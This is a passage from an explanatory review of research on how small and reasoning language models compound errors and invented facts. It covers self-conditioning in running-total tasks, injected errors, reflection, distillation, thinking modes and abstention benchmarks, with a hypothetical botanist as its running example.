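Suppose q̄ is 2 percent and c is 0.1, so each earlier error adds 10 percentage points to the error probability. That probability then rises from 2 percent at the first step to 4.7 percent at step 10 and 12 percent at step 20.

The table uses the same rule and made-up values to compare a chain whose first step is right with one whose first step is wrong.

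| Probability of an error at | First step right | First step wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 2% | 12% |
| Step 5 | 3% | 16% |
| Step 10 | 4% | 26% |
| Step 20 | 11% | 67% |

Between steps 2 and 20, the first chain would contain about one error on average and the second about six. If errors had no effect on later steps, each chain would average about 0.4 errors.

Liu and colleagues present the formula as a qualitative approximation and did not fit it to data. It assumes that every step is equally hard, every error does the same harm and the harm never fades. With these values, the overall error probability would pass 100 percent at step 43, so the formula can't hold for long chains. It also treats an invented middle name and an invented university as equally harmful, although only the university affects the answer to the Merrow question.

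### A wrong number that persists

Sinha and colleagues scored their task in a way that leaves out the most direct effect of a false step, which is that later steps inherit it. In a follow-up from October 2026, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval measured this effect by having a small model, Qwen3 8B, keep a ledger for 400 steps with its reasoning mode off. At each step the model received a record and had to number it, copy its code, add two integers, and flag the code if it had already seen it.

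To number the records, the model only has to add 1 to the previous number, and it made no numbering errors in 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps. A 4-billion-parameter version made errors in 14 of 20 runs. Serval then placed a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs. The model rarely recovered after an error, and in a repeat on a second machine, about 63 percent of all lines had the wrong number. The error rate for copying codes and adding integers showed no clear change.

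In another experiment, Serval raised one of the model's own numbers by 10, about a quarter of the way through the ledger. A count that should have run 100, 101, 102 would now run 100, 111, 112. The jump was visible in the context, but in all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number, correctly adding 1 on each new line, and was still 10 too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later.

When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every record, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant text, the numbering failed in 15 of 20 runs without reminders and in none with them. It failed in 19 runs when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminders.

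A single reminder was much less reliable. Serval gave one right after the first error in each of the 15 runs with an error. In five of them the model never returned to the right count, and in four others it recovered for at least five steps but later went wrong again. Only four runs stayed correct to the end. In the five runs that never recovered, the model's next number continued from its own wrong one, even though that was the only wrong number in the history and the true count appeared right before the new record.

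The task told the model to carry the previous number forward, so some of this persistence comes from following instructions. The reminders also came from an experimenter who knew the true count, but nobody could supply a similar reminder about where Ada Merrow studied.

Serval's results also suggest that earlier errors don't explain every late one. The model missed more duplicates, and flagged more new codes as duplicates, in the second half of the ledger. The rise remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error in the history, although this left just five late errors on each machine. Duplicates from much earlier in the ledger are harder to recognize.

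### What carries over to invented facts

The errors in both experiments are execution errors, meaning that the models had every number they needed but used them incorrectly. The error rates therefore can't be applied to invented facts, and the fix in Qwen3 may not work for them either. A reasoning model can ignore a wrong total and recompute it from the dictionary, but it has no data from which to work out Merrow's university.

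False text in the context makes further false text more likely, beyond the effect of length, and this is the finding most likely to carry over. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found the same pattern in long answers. Models were more accurate near the beginning of an answer than later. When the researchers changed how much of the answer so far was correct, the accuracy of what followed changed too. Errors anywhere in the earlier text had about twice the effect of errors among the last ten items. Longer answers were also less accurate even when the share of correct earlier content stayed the same.

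If that holds for factual writing, an invented university could affect more than the sentence about its founding date. A model that goes on to describe Merrow's career, publications and students may invent more freely because the text already contains inventions, even if the later claims don't logically depend on Uppsala.

Withdrawing a false claim may not fully undo its effect. A model that writes "Wait, I have no record of her" still has "Uppsala" in its context. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts left in their context. Performance dropped by 10 to 20 percent, and errors in the new attempts tended to be similar in structure to the old ones. The effect persisted even when the models received outside feedback or correctly verified their earlier work.

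A small model's initial confidence may not protect it from the effect of earlier wrong answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) gave models 50 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, with and without wrong answers in their own earlier turns, and correlated each model's scores on the questions across the two conditions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the questions a model answered most reliably without the wrong answers were still the ones it answered best with them.

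| Model | After 2 wrong turns | After 10 wrong turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.36 | 0.31 |

After ten wrong turns, the Gemma models' results in the two conditions were almost uncorrelated. But the questions are very hard for models of this size, so guessing in both conditions may explain some of the low correlation.

Some evidence also comes from agents, which are programs that let a language model take a series of actions. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 percent on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates are rough, since an agent that repeats a bad search may be continuing its own pattern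 or may fail to find a better option each time.

### Where failures begin

Errors in a real chain of thought may cluster at particular points, whereas in the running-total task they can occur at any turn. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such points in text that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote while working on problems from two American mathematics competitions, the AMC and the AIME. The researchers split each chain of thought at its blank lines and had a large model, Gemini 3 Pro, judge each segment. People checked the quality of the labels. A segment counted as invalid if it introduced an error that prevented the model from reaching the right answer.

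More than 85 percent of the failures began in the first 30 percent of the chain. In 43.5 percent of the failed chains, only one segment was invalid. The judge assessed each segment given the ones before it, so a segment could count as valid even if it built on an earlier mistake, as the last sentence of the Merrow answer does.

The 85 percent partly reflects how long the model kept writing after it went wrong. Failed chains were much longer than successful ones, and most of the extra text came after the error. An error in segment 20 is halfway through a chain that stops at segment 40, but in the first fifth of one that continues to segment 100.

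Zhu and colleagues write that the text after an error reasons plausibly and stays consistent with the initial false premise, a pattern they call an "epistemic spiral". Their printed examples don't fit this description. In one, the 1.5-billion-parameter model sets up a geometry problem correctly, treats the large numbers as a sign of error, and keeps rechecking and switching methods until it runs out of space. In another, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly calculates a wavelength of 4.49 centimeters and then rejects it as impossibly long for light from an atom. Both models treated correct work as suspect, which is nearly the opposite of building on an invention. The examples don't disprove the general description, but they show that a long chain can fail without resting on a false premise.

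The researchers also went back to the last valid segment before each failure and let the model continue from there several times. In more than 20 percent of the failed chains, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. The model was therefore capable of solving those problems and had taken a wrong turn. (This result is part of the case for GUARD, their method for stepping in when a model becomes uncertain.)

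Restarting from a point before the error removes the error from the context, so this result does not show that a model can recover once it has written something false. The figure also depends on the number of attempts, and someone who already knows the answer has to pick out the successful one. A restart could therefore help with a fact that the model has stored and retrieves unreliably, but not with Merrow's university.

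### Early errors and late errors

In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that late errors are the dangerous ones. They took Qwen2.5 7B's correct solutions to school math problems, slightly changed a number in one step, and let the model continue from there. The table shows the results for four-step problems.

| Position of the injected error | Correct final answers |
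|---|---|
| No error | 96% |
| Step 2 | 81% |
| Step 3 | 66% |
| Step 4 | 44% |

Reversing an operation, such as writing a minus sign instead of a plus, had a similar effect. In three-step problems, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points when the error was in step 2 and by 57 points when it was in step 3. The researchers attribute the larger drop to the model's growing commitment to its line of reasoning, which makes it less able to revise that reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the last step contains the answer. In a four-step problem, the model has two more steps in which to correct an error made in step 2, but after an error in step 4 it only has to repeat the result.

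The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper contains two conflicting sets of figures. In its appendix, changing numbers lowered accuracy by 60, 60 and 62 points at steps 2, 3 and 4, which would mean that the position of the error hardly mattered. Tsui found that Qwen2.5 7B answered 19 percent of problems from the same collection correctly after an injected error. That is closer to the appendix figures than to the 81 percent in the table, though Tsui used a different method to create the errors.

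The figures in the table, even if right, are consistent with the finding that most failures begin early. Zhu and colleagues measured where the errors behind failed answers begin, while Zhang and colleagues measured how much damage an error does at a given position. Suppose 400 chains contain an early error and 20 contain a late one. If early errors spoil the answer 15 percent of the time and late ones 50 percent, early errors would cause 60 wrong answers and late errors 10. About 86 percent of the failures would then begin early, even though a late error would be more than three times as likely to spoil the answer.

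"Late" also means different things in the two studies. A four-step school math problem has almost no room between the first error and the answer. A chain of thought on a competition problem can continue for thousands of tokens after an error, so the model has plenty of room to correct even an error made halfway through.

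## Whether longer reasoning corrects the invention or entrenches it

Longer reasoning could either remove an invention or entrench it. A reasoning model might write two thousand words about Ada Merrow before it names a year. Each step is another chance to notice that nothing supports the claim about Uppsala. But each step can also build on the claim, and false text in the context makes further false text more likely.

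The hopeful expectation is easy to put in numbers. If each check catches the invention with probability r, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n checks catches it is

**1 − (1 − r)ⁿ**

If r is 0.1 and the checks are independent, ten checks would catch the invention 65 percent of the time. The model's checks are not independent, because they all draw on the same parameters and context. If the model has learned nothing about Merrow, r may be close to zero on every check, and ten checks would help little more than one.

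### Following false claims through a chain of thought

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, traced false claims from the step where they appeared to the final answer. They chose Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that define internet protocols, as the subject because people could check every claim. The results come from a large model, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters.

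DeepSeek-R1 answered 1,515 questions five times each. For 439 questions that asked for a plain fact, such as which older document RFC 3866 replaced, the model gave the same wrong answer at least four times out of five. Another 484 asked why a protocol works as it does but each contained three false statements, and at least four of the five answers failed to correct them all. For comparison, the set also included 500 ordinary "why" questions that the model always answered correctly and 92 questions with false statements that it always corrected.

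Under human supervision, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, marked the false claims in each chain of thought. It then labeled each one as adopted, corrected or rejected by the rest of the chain.

| | Plain facts, answered wrongly | False statements in the question, not all corrected | Ordinary "why" questions, answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per chain | 53 | 39 | 37 |
| The model's own false claims per chain | 6.7 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
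| Adopted | 46% | 56% | 74% |
| Corrected | 42% | 34% | 16% |
| Rejected | 13% | 10% | 11% |
| Reflections per chain | 9.3 | 7.1 | 4.4 |

Even in chains that ended in a wrong answer, the model corrected or rejected about half of its own false claims, but it still adopted about three per chain. As the last column shows, the successful chains adopted an even larger share of their false claims, which is a reason not to read too much into the adoption rates. Those chains averaged fewer than one false claim each. The main difference between success and failure in this experiment was how many false claims the model made.

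In the questions with false statements, the model adopted 26 percent of the user's errors, corrected 29 percent and rejected 45 percent. Within the same chains, it was about twice as likely to adopt its own false claims as the user's. This fits the self-correction blind spot, although the two sets of errors were not matched. The researchers created the user's errors by altering real protocol text, whereas the model's own errors were necessarily claims to which it had assigned enough probability to generate them.

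The user's errors also led to new inventions. One question wrongly assumed that certain network nodes must verify a checksum, which detects accidental damage to data, to prevent forgery of a separate security code. The model noticed the flaw, writing that the security code already relies on a secret key and so should not need the checksum. It then invented a fact to repair the question, supposing that the code might travel inside the data that the checksum covers, and based its answer on that.

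A model can invent the evidence it uses to check its answer, as the model did when asked about RFC 3866. The document is about language tags in directories, but the model gave it an invented title about email headers. After changing its mind several times, it described a web search result with an author and a date. The result had the same invented title, so the model had made that up too. It wrongly concluded that RFC 3866 had replaced no earlier document.

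### Does reflection cause the errors?

Lu and colleagues counted 2.12 times as many reflections in the reasoning chains with wrong plain facts as in the correct chains. They conclude that reflection amplifies hallucination, because the model returns to a false claim and becomes more confident in it without new support. They acknowledge that this conclusion rests on reading the chains and that they did not measure the model's confidence.

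Some of the difference comes from length, since the failed chains contained more claims. Per claim, they had only about 1.5 times as many reflections. The questions also differed, since recalling which document replaced which is a different task from explaining why a protocol works. A model that struggles to recall something will probably hesitate more and make more errors, in which case reflection would accompany the errors without causing them.

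On questions with false statements, chains that corrected all of the statements averaged 1,254 tokens, compared with 1,173 for chains that did not. If length itself entrenched errors, we would expect the chains that corrected everything to be shorter, though the questions may have differed in difficulty.

To test cause and effect, the researchers edited the chains of reasoning in 40 hallucinated cases. They inserted a correction before, at or after the first false claim in each, then had a model continue from the edited text. The new chain incorporated the correction in 71.8 percent of cases, but only 22.5 percent of the wrong outcomes became right. Early corrections changed more of the subsequent reasoning than late ones.

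Entrenchment is only one possible explanation for this result, although the evidence looks strong. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original chains, while a distilled model with 14 billion parameters wrote the continuations. The smaller model may have lacked facts needed for the rest of the answer. The reviewers also counted a hallucination as persistent if the new answer contained any factual error. In one case, the correction made the model drop one false claim, but another remained and the answer was still wrong.

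The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that reflection mostly confirms the model's first answer instead of changing it. Training on chains that contain reflection improves results, but mainly because the first attempt is more often right. If that holds for factual questions, the model settles on many inventions before it starts reflecting, and reflection neither removes them nor makes them much worse.

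### Small models and their distilled versions

Many small reasoning models are distilled from larger ones. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared ordinary models with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on three tests. TruthfulQA has questions that can lead a model to repeat common human misconceptions, HalluQA is a similar test in Chinese, and in HaluEval the model picks the correct answer from two candidates. The table shows how often each model was wrong or untruthful.

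| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 63% | 62% | 68% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 93% | 88% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 74% | 63% | 88% |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 91% | 85% | 95% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 82% | 75% | 80% |

Li and Ng report a difference in the same direction for the model pairs with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model did better than the distilled 7-billion-parameter one but still did worse than the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on all three tests.

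The HaluEval figures are hard to accept as a measure of invention. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. Even the ordinary models did worse than that, and the distilled Qwen 7B was wrong 88 percent of the time. It either strongly preferred the false answer or often failed to return a usable one. It also solved 93 percent of the problems on a standard mathematics test, so it could follow instructions and finish an answer in at least some settings.

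Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval cases that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not, to find out where R1's errors came from. Most of the wrong answers followed from a false step in the chain of thought. In the next largest group, the reasoning was right but the final answer contradicted it. In others, R1 wrote down what it needed for the right answer, but kept reasoning and reached a wrong one. Both models are very large, so the proportions may differ in small models.

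Their explanation is that training rewarded only the final answer. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a question, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Suppose an attempt is right with probability p and earns one point if right and nothing otherwise. By their formula, the variance of the resulting updates, divided by the square of their average, is about

**(1 − p) / p**

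This is 1 when p is 0.5 and 99 when p is 0.01, so training is erratic on questions the model seldom gets right. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never receives a reward, so training doesn't move it toward a different one. Training also doesn't penalize a false intermediate step if the final answer is right.

This can't directly explain the results for the distilled models, which were trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's text, without such rewards. The imitation itself may be the problem, because that text contains many facts that a small model has not stored, and the small model may learn to state facts of that kind whether or not it has stored them.

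### The dispute over reasoning training

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, argue that the harm comes from incomplete training. Developers usually train leading reasoning models first on written examples of long reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, but some small models get only one of these stages. The researchers compared 12 reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on two sets of factual questions, the very hard SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA. In four of the 12 pairs, the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Each cell in the table gives accuracy before and after reasoning training.

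| Reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | Both stages | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| DeepMath-Zero (7B) | Reinforcement learning only | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Examples only | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

All four models trained with both stages improved on both tests, but only one of them was small. Its developers had not released the model they trained it from, so the researchers compared it with a related chat model instead. For small models, the evidence that incomplete training hurts factual accuracy is therefore much stronger than the evidence that complete training helps.

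Lower accuracy does not always mean more invention. Yao and colleagues found that some models repeated the same flawed idea until they ran out of space, which happened in 15 to 18 percent of DeepMath-Zero's wrong outputs. Asked what one character said to another in an episode of *House of the Dragon*, the model wrote a line about life as a game of fear, repeated it with small changes and never gave an answer. This repetition is the most literal form of entrenchment, and the score counts it as a wrong answer.

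The paper also claims that incomplete training erases information about uncertainty from a model's internal states. The evidence is a table of how well a classifier could predict correct answers from those states. Nine of its ten figures are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, which suggests a copying error, so the claim needs new evidence.

The two groups disagree most clearly about DeepSeek-R1, which had both stages of training. Yao and colleagues found that it beat DeepSeek-V3 on SimpleQA, 28.5 to 23.8 percent, and on TriviaQA, 79.0 to 76.8 percent. Li and Ng found that it did worse on all three of their tests, including a drop from 53.0 to 45.2 percent on TruthfulQA. Both results can be true, because a model could get better at recalling facts, which SimpleQA and TriviaQA measure, and also become more likely to repeat misconceptions, which TruthfulQA measures.

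Neither comparison shows that reasoning itself made the difference. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, points out that the data, rewards and training method all differ within each pair. It recommends starting from one base model, changing only the rewards, and repeating the training several times. An experiment by Li and Ng suggests that the rewards matter, since models with 7 and 8 billion parameters became more truthful when training also rewarded factually accurate steps.

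### Thinking on and off in the same model

Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of thought, so researchers can test the effect of thinking without changing the training. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this on TriviaQA in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, and reported how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. The table converts the first number into a share of the answers that were wrong without thinking, and the second into a share of those that were right.

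| Qwen3 model | Right without thinking | Right answers lost with thinking | Wrong answers corrected with thinking | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 25% | 22% | 16% | +6.9 points |
| 4B | 40% | 15% | 20% | +6.3 points |
| 8B | 52% | 14% | 25% | +4.2 points |
| 14B | 59% | 11% | 26% | +3.7 points |
| 32B | 61% | 10% | 26% | +4.0 points |

Thinking improved overall accuracy at every model size, which is evidence against the view that long reasoning mainly entrenches errors. But in the smallest model, thinking spoiled a larger share of the right answers than it corrected of the wrong ones. Accuracy rose only because that model started with three times as many wrong answers as right ones. As model size increased, thinking spoiled a smaller share of right answers and corrected a larger share of wrong ones.

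Some of these changes are due to chance. Both modes pick tokens partly at random, so two runs without thinking would also disagree on some questions. Chance should matter less for the overall gain, because random gains and losses partly cancel out.

One model correctly answered without thinking that Australia administers Christmas Island, but with thinking it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Reasoning that led a model away from a right answer often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". In Tsui's experiments, "Wait" helped models recover from errors, but on ordinary questions such second-guessing can make a model abandon a correct answer.

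The gain almost disappeared on harder questions. On SimpleQA, thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 3.7 to 4.0 percent and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 4.2 to 5.0 percent. Bojie Li found no gain from reasoning on the most obscure facts.

### Starting from a flawed first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, tested recovery more directly by giving models a bad beginning. They took two small reasoning models' correct solutions to problems from mathematics competitions, removed the sentences that stated the answer outright, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever else it appeared. They then added the word "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

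| Model | Correct after an unaltered first step | Correct after an altered first step | Tokens written after an altered step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 1,120 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 8,087 |

Qwen3 8B wrote about seven times as much and depended less on the first step. It recovered from more of the false first steps but also abandoned more of the true ones. The models differ in other ways too, so length may not be the reason. Still, the pattern resembles the TriviaQA results, where thinking corrected some answers and spoiled others.

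Liao and colleagues also built a benchmark from a model's own errors. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model wrote first steps for competition problems, and the researchers kept 495 steps from which it could not immediately give the right answer. They then let that model and a 14-billion-parameter one continue from each step. At least one of the models reached the right answer in 194 cases, or 39 percent. The researchers removed those as too easy and selected 53 problems from the rest, each with one flawed first step.

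Most of the eight reasoning models tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower when they had to start from the flawed step instead of from the question alone, a loss of about two to six of the 53 problems. Only Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, did no worse, and even it solved just 47.2 percent of the problems. Recovery also took extra work, since models wrote more when they started from a flawed step.

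The benchmark excludes every beginning from which the two distilled models had recovered, so it cannot show how often small models recover in general. The number of first steps that contain an error is also uncertain, because the researchers selected the steps for leading to wrong answers and marked the mistakes in only two. A first step could be correct but leave the hard part of the problem undone.

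There are no comparable figures here for invented facts, because all the problems were mathematical. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* proposes a suitable experiment: plant premises that the evidence supports, contradicts or does not mention, and measure how often later steps use them. The Merrow claim would be a premise that the evidence does not mention.

### What the model can check against

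In the running-total experiments by Sinha and colleagues, thinking removed self-conditioning from Qwen3 models entirely. In the RFC 3866 chain, the model reversed itself several times and still kept the invented title. The results differ because the Qwen3 models could recompute the total from the context, whereas the title of RFC 3866 was not in the context and the model could only try again to recall it. Competition problems are like the running totals in that their statements contain everything needed for the solution, although finding it is much harder than adding.

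*HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial worlds whose facts are fully known, found a related split in large models. Extended thinking cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 2.8 to 1.1 percent on questions it could answer by reading the context carefully, but raised the rate from 19.7 to 24.0 percent on questions where it had to work out what would happen next. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern. The paper suggests that longer reasoning gives a model more room to make up plausible intermediate states.

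When a fact is not in the context, longer reasoning helps mainly if the model has stored it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separated facts that large models had stored but could not recall directly from facts they had not stored. Thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts and only 5 to 15 percent of the others. Small models store fewer facts, so a larger share of their errors should involve facts they have not stored, which thinking rarely recovers.

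*Thinking to Recall* (2026) examines why thinking helps models recall stored facts even when there is nothing to derive. One reason is that extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, and another is that related facts in the chain make the right answer easier to retrieve. The same process can also cause errors. Answers are correct less often when the chain contains invented facts. Suppose a model is asked where a real botanist studied, and the answer is Lund. Correctly writing that she collected plants in southern Sweden may make "Lund" more likely, while inventing a friendship with a professor at Uppsala may make "Uppsala" more likely.

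The best result Merrow can reach through a chain of thought is to abstain, and reasoning training may make that harder. Hu and colleagues cite findings that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to abstain, even on questions that have no answer. They also describe models that identify a missing premise early in the chain and then use the rest of it to guess what the user meant.

*PhantomBench* (2026), which asks models about things that do not exist, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in ordinary ones. Longer reasoning did not seem to be the cause, because a larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. The form of the question mattered more. Reasoning models were more likely than ordinary ones to abstain when asked whether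 something existed, but they did considerably worse on other questions about it. If that pattern holds, a reasoning model would be more likely than an ordinary one to abstain when asked whether Ada Merrow existed, but also more likely to name a university when asked where she studied.

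## How often small models do this

Researchers have usually measured the three factors in the product (invention, adoption and failure to withdraw) separately, on different models and tasks. Several of the figures also measure something slightly different from the probability they seem to measure.

### Two ways to count wrong answers

The simplest test of invention is to ask a model short factual questions without letting it look anything up, as SimpleQA does. In the comparisons by Yao and colleagues and by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, no small model answered more than about 7 percent of SimpleQA's questions correctly. But accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the other questions a model got wrong and how many it declined to answer.

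The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) counts the two separately. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, and it measures what a model can recall without search tools or documents. Suppose a small model and a large one each answer 100 such questions, with these made-up results:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong | 45 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 45 | 10 |
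| Error rate (wrong, out of all questions) | 45% | 30% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong, out of questions not answered correctly) | 50% | 75% |

The large model makes fewer errors but has a higher hallucination rate, because it seldom admits ignorance when it doesn't know the answer. The two rates are related by

**error rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)**

which gives 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 for the small model and 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30 for the large one. A small model can therefore make more errors than a large one even if it guesses less readily, simply because it knows less.

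Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and does not penalize refusals. It runs from −100 to 100, and a score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. The small model in the example would score −35 and the large one 30. The scoring method is close to the one Kalai and colleagues recommend, with the confidence threshold set at 0.5.

For questions about Ada Merrow, the two rates are the same. No answer about her university can be right, so accuracy is zero and the hallucination rate covers every question. For real botanists, the error rate is the better estimate of how often a reply contains a false claim. Neither rate is exactly P(invented), because some wrong answers repeat an outdated fact or a common misconception that the model learned in training.

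### Large models also guess

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, the best models scored only slightly above 0 on the index. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates.

A year later, large models still differed widely in how often they guessed. Artificial Analysis reported in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026) gave rates of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. All four were among the leading models of the time, so a model's general ability is a poor guide to how often it will guess when it doesn't know the answer.

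Size has a more predictable effect on how much a model knows, as Bojie Li's tests of open models showed. If a small model knows 10 percent of the answers, a large one knows 60 percent, and each guesses on half of the questions it can't answer, the small one gives 45 wrong answers per 100 questions and the large one gives 20. To give as few wrong answers as the large model, the small one would have to guess on only 22 percent of the questions it can't answer.

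OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, follow this pattern. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that gpt-oss-20b did poorly on both knowledge and reliability. gpt-oss-120b did well on a broad set of other tests but poorly on the AA-Omniscience index because of its high hallucination rate. Even gpt-oss-20b, with about 21 billion parameters, is above the usual size limit for a small model.

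Comparing hallucination rates across model sizes is imperfect because each model's rate covers a different set of questions, the ones it failed to answer correctly. A large model gets the easy questions right, so its rate describes its behavior on obscure facts. A small model's rate also includes questions about fairly familiar people and places, where it may be less likely to abstain because the names are common in its training data. A fairer comparison would use only questions that both models fail to answer correctly.

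### When the test supplies the answer

Many published scores come from multiple-choice tests, which hide some of the guessing. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 3,076 medical questions to 14 models. Four of the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters: Qwen 3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and MedGemma 4B. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the lowest score of any model was 67.5 percent, above the passing mark of 60 percent.

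With four choices per question, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time. If the lowest-scoring model guessed at random whenever it hadn't learned the answer, then it had learned about 57 percent of the answers, and lucky guesses on the other 43 percent added about 11 points to its score. This is a rough estimate, because real models can often rule out a choice or two.

The researchers then removed the choices from three of the four question sets and had another model compare the free-text answers with the official ones. Average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent. The two medical models, MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, had the largest drops.

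A small model that passes a medical exam may therefore state many false things when a doctor asks it an open question. But the drop does not measure how often the model invents facts, because some exam questions make little sense without their choices, a reasonable answer may differ from the official one, and a refusal would count the same as a false diagnosis.

On the multiple-choice version, the smaller models scored an average of 8.7 points lower than the larger ones. "Smaller" here means smaller than another model from the same company, so the group includes DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

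### A false equation in a partial solution

The most useful figures on adoption come from Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*. They gave 13 models school math problems with partial solutions and asked them to finish the solutions, using 100 problems per condition. In one version, they changed the result of an equation in the last step of the partial solution. For example, the partial solution to a problem about a video game might give the total for 9 groups of 4 players as 15 people instead of 36.

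The table gives results for seven of the models. The last column divides the drop in accuracy by the accuracy with the true equation.

| Model | Right with the true equation | Right with the false equation | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% | 36% |
| Ministral 8B | 98% | 69% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% | 26% |
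| Mistral Large | 97% | 89% | 8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 96% | 3% |

Accuracy fell most for the smallest models, by 58 percentage points for Ministral 3B, 56 for Gemma 3 4B and 35 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 8 or less for the largest models. All but one of the models could finish at least 95 percent of the problems when the equation was true, so a lack of mathematical ability explains little of the difference. The small models often did the remaining steps with the wrong number.

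A false claim can disrupt a model's reasoning even when the model doesn't adopt it as a premise, so not every lost answer is a case of adoption. Another version of the test kept the true equation and added that the problem's author believed a false one. In a problem about a person who does 5 more squats each day, the added claim was that 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B did not use the number 4, but it reinterpreted the problem so that the daily increase itself grew, and answered 60 instead of 45.

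That version also shows how much having the true value in the context helps. Ministral 3B lost 58 points when a false equation replaced the true one, but only 7 when the false equation was added after the true one. Gemma 3 4B lost 56 and 7, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 and 17. The comparison isn't perfect, because the added claims were often absurd and the prompt attributed them to someone else. Still, it suggests that small models adopt a false number much more readily when the true one isn't in the context. The same condition holds in the Merrow answer, where "Uppsala" is the only university in the context.

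Irrelevant details did little harm. When the researchers added unnecessary facts to a correct solution, such as a character's birth year, Ministral 3B lost 6 points and the other three models with 8 billion parameters or fewer lost none. Inventing a middle name for Merrow would probably do just as little harm.

### Whose error was it?

The false equation was almost certainly in the user's message rather than the model's turn, so these figures apply less directly to a model's own inventions. The paper doesn't print its prompt, but it describes giving the models a partial solution along with the question. The models' replies also refer to "the partial solution" as something they had received. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected a figure that it said was wrong in the partial solution.

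Tsui's results support this reading. Llama 3.1 8B scored 61 percent here, close to the 65 percent it scored in Tsui's test when the error was in the user's message and far above the 2 percent when the error was in its own turn. Because of this blind spot, the losses in *Fragile Thoughts* may underestimate how often small models build on their own errors.

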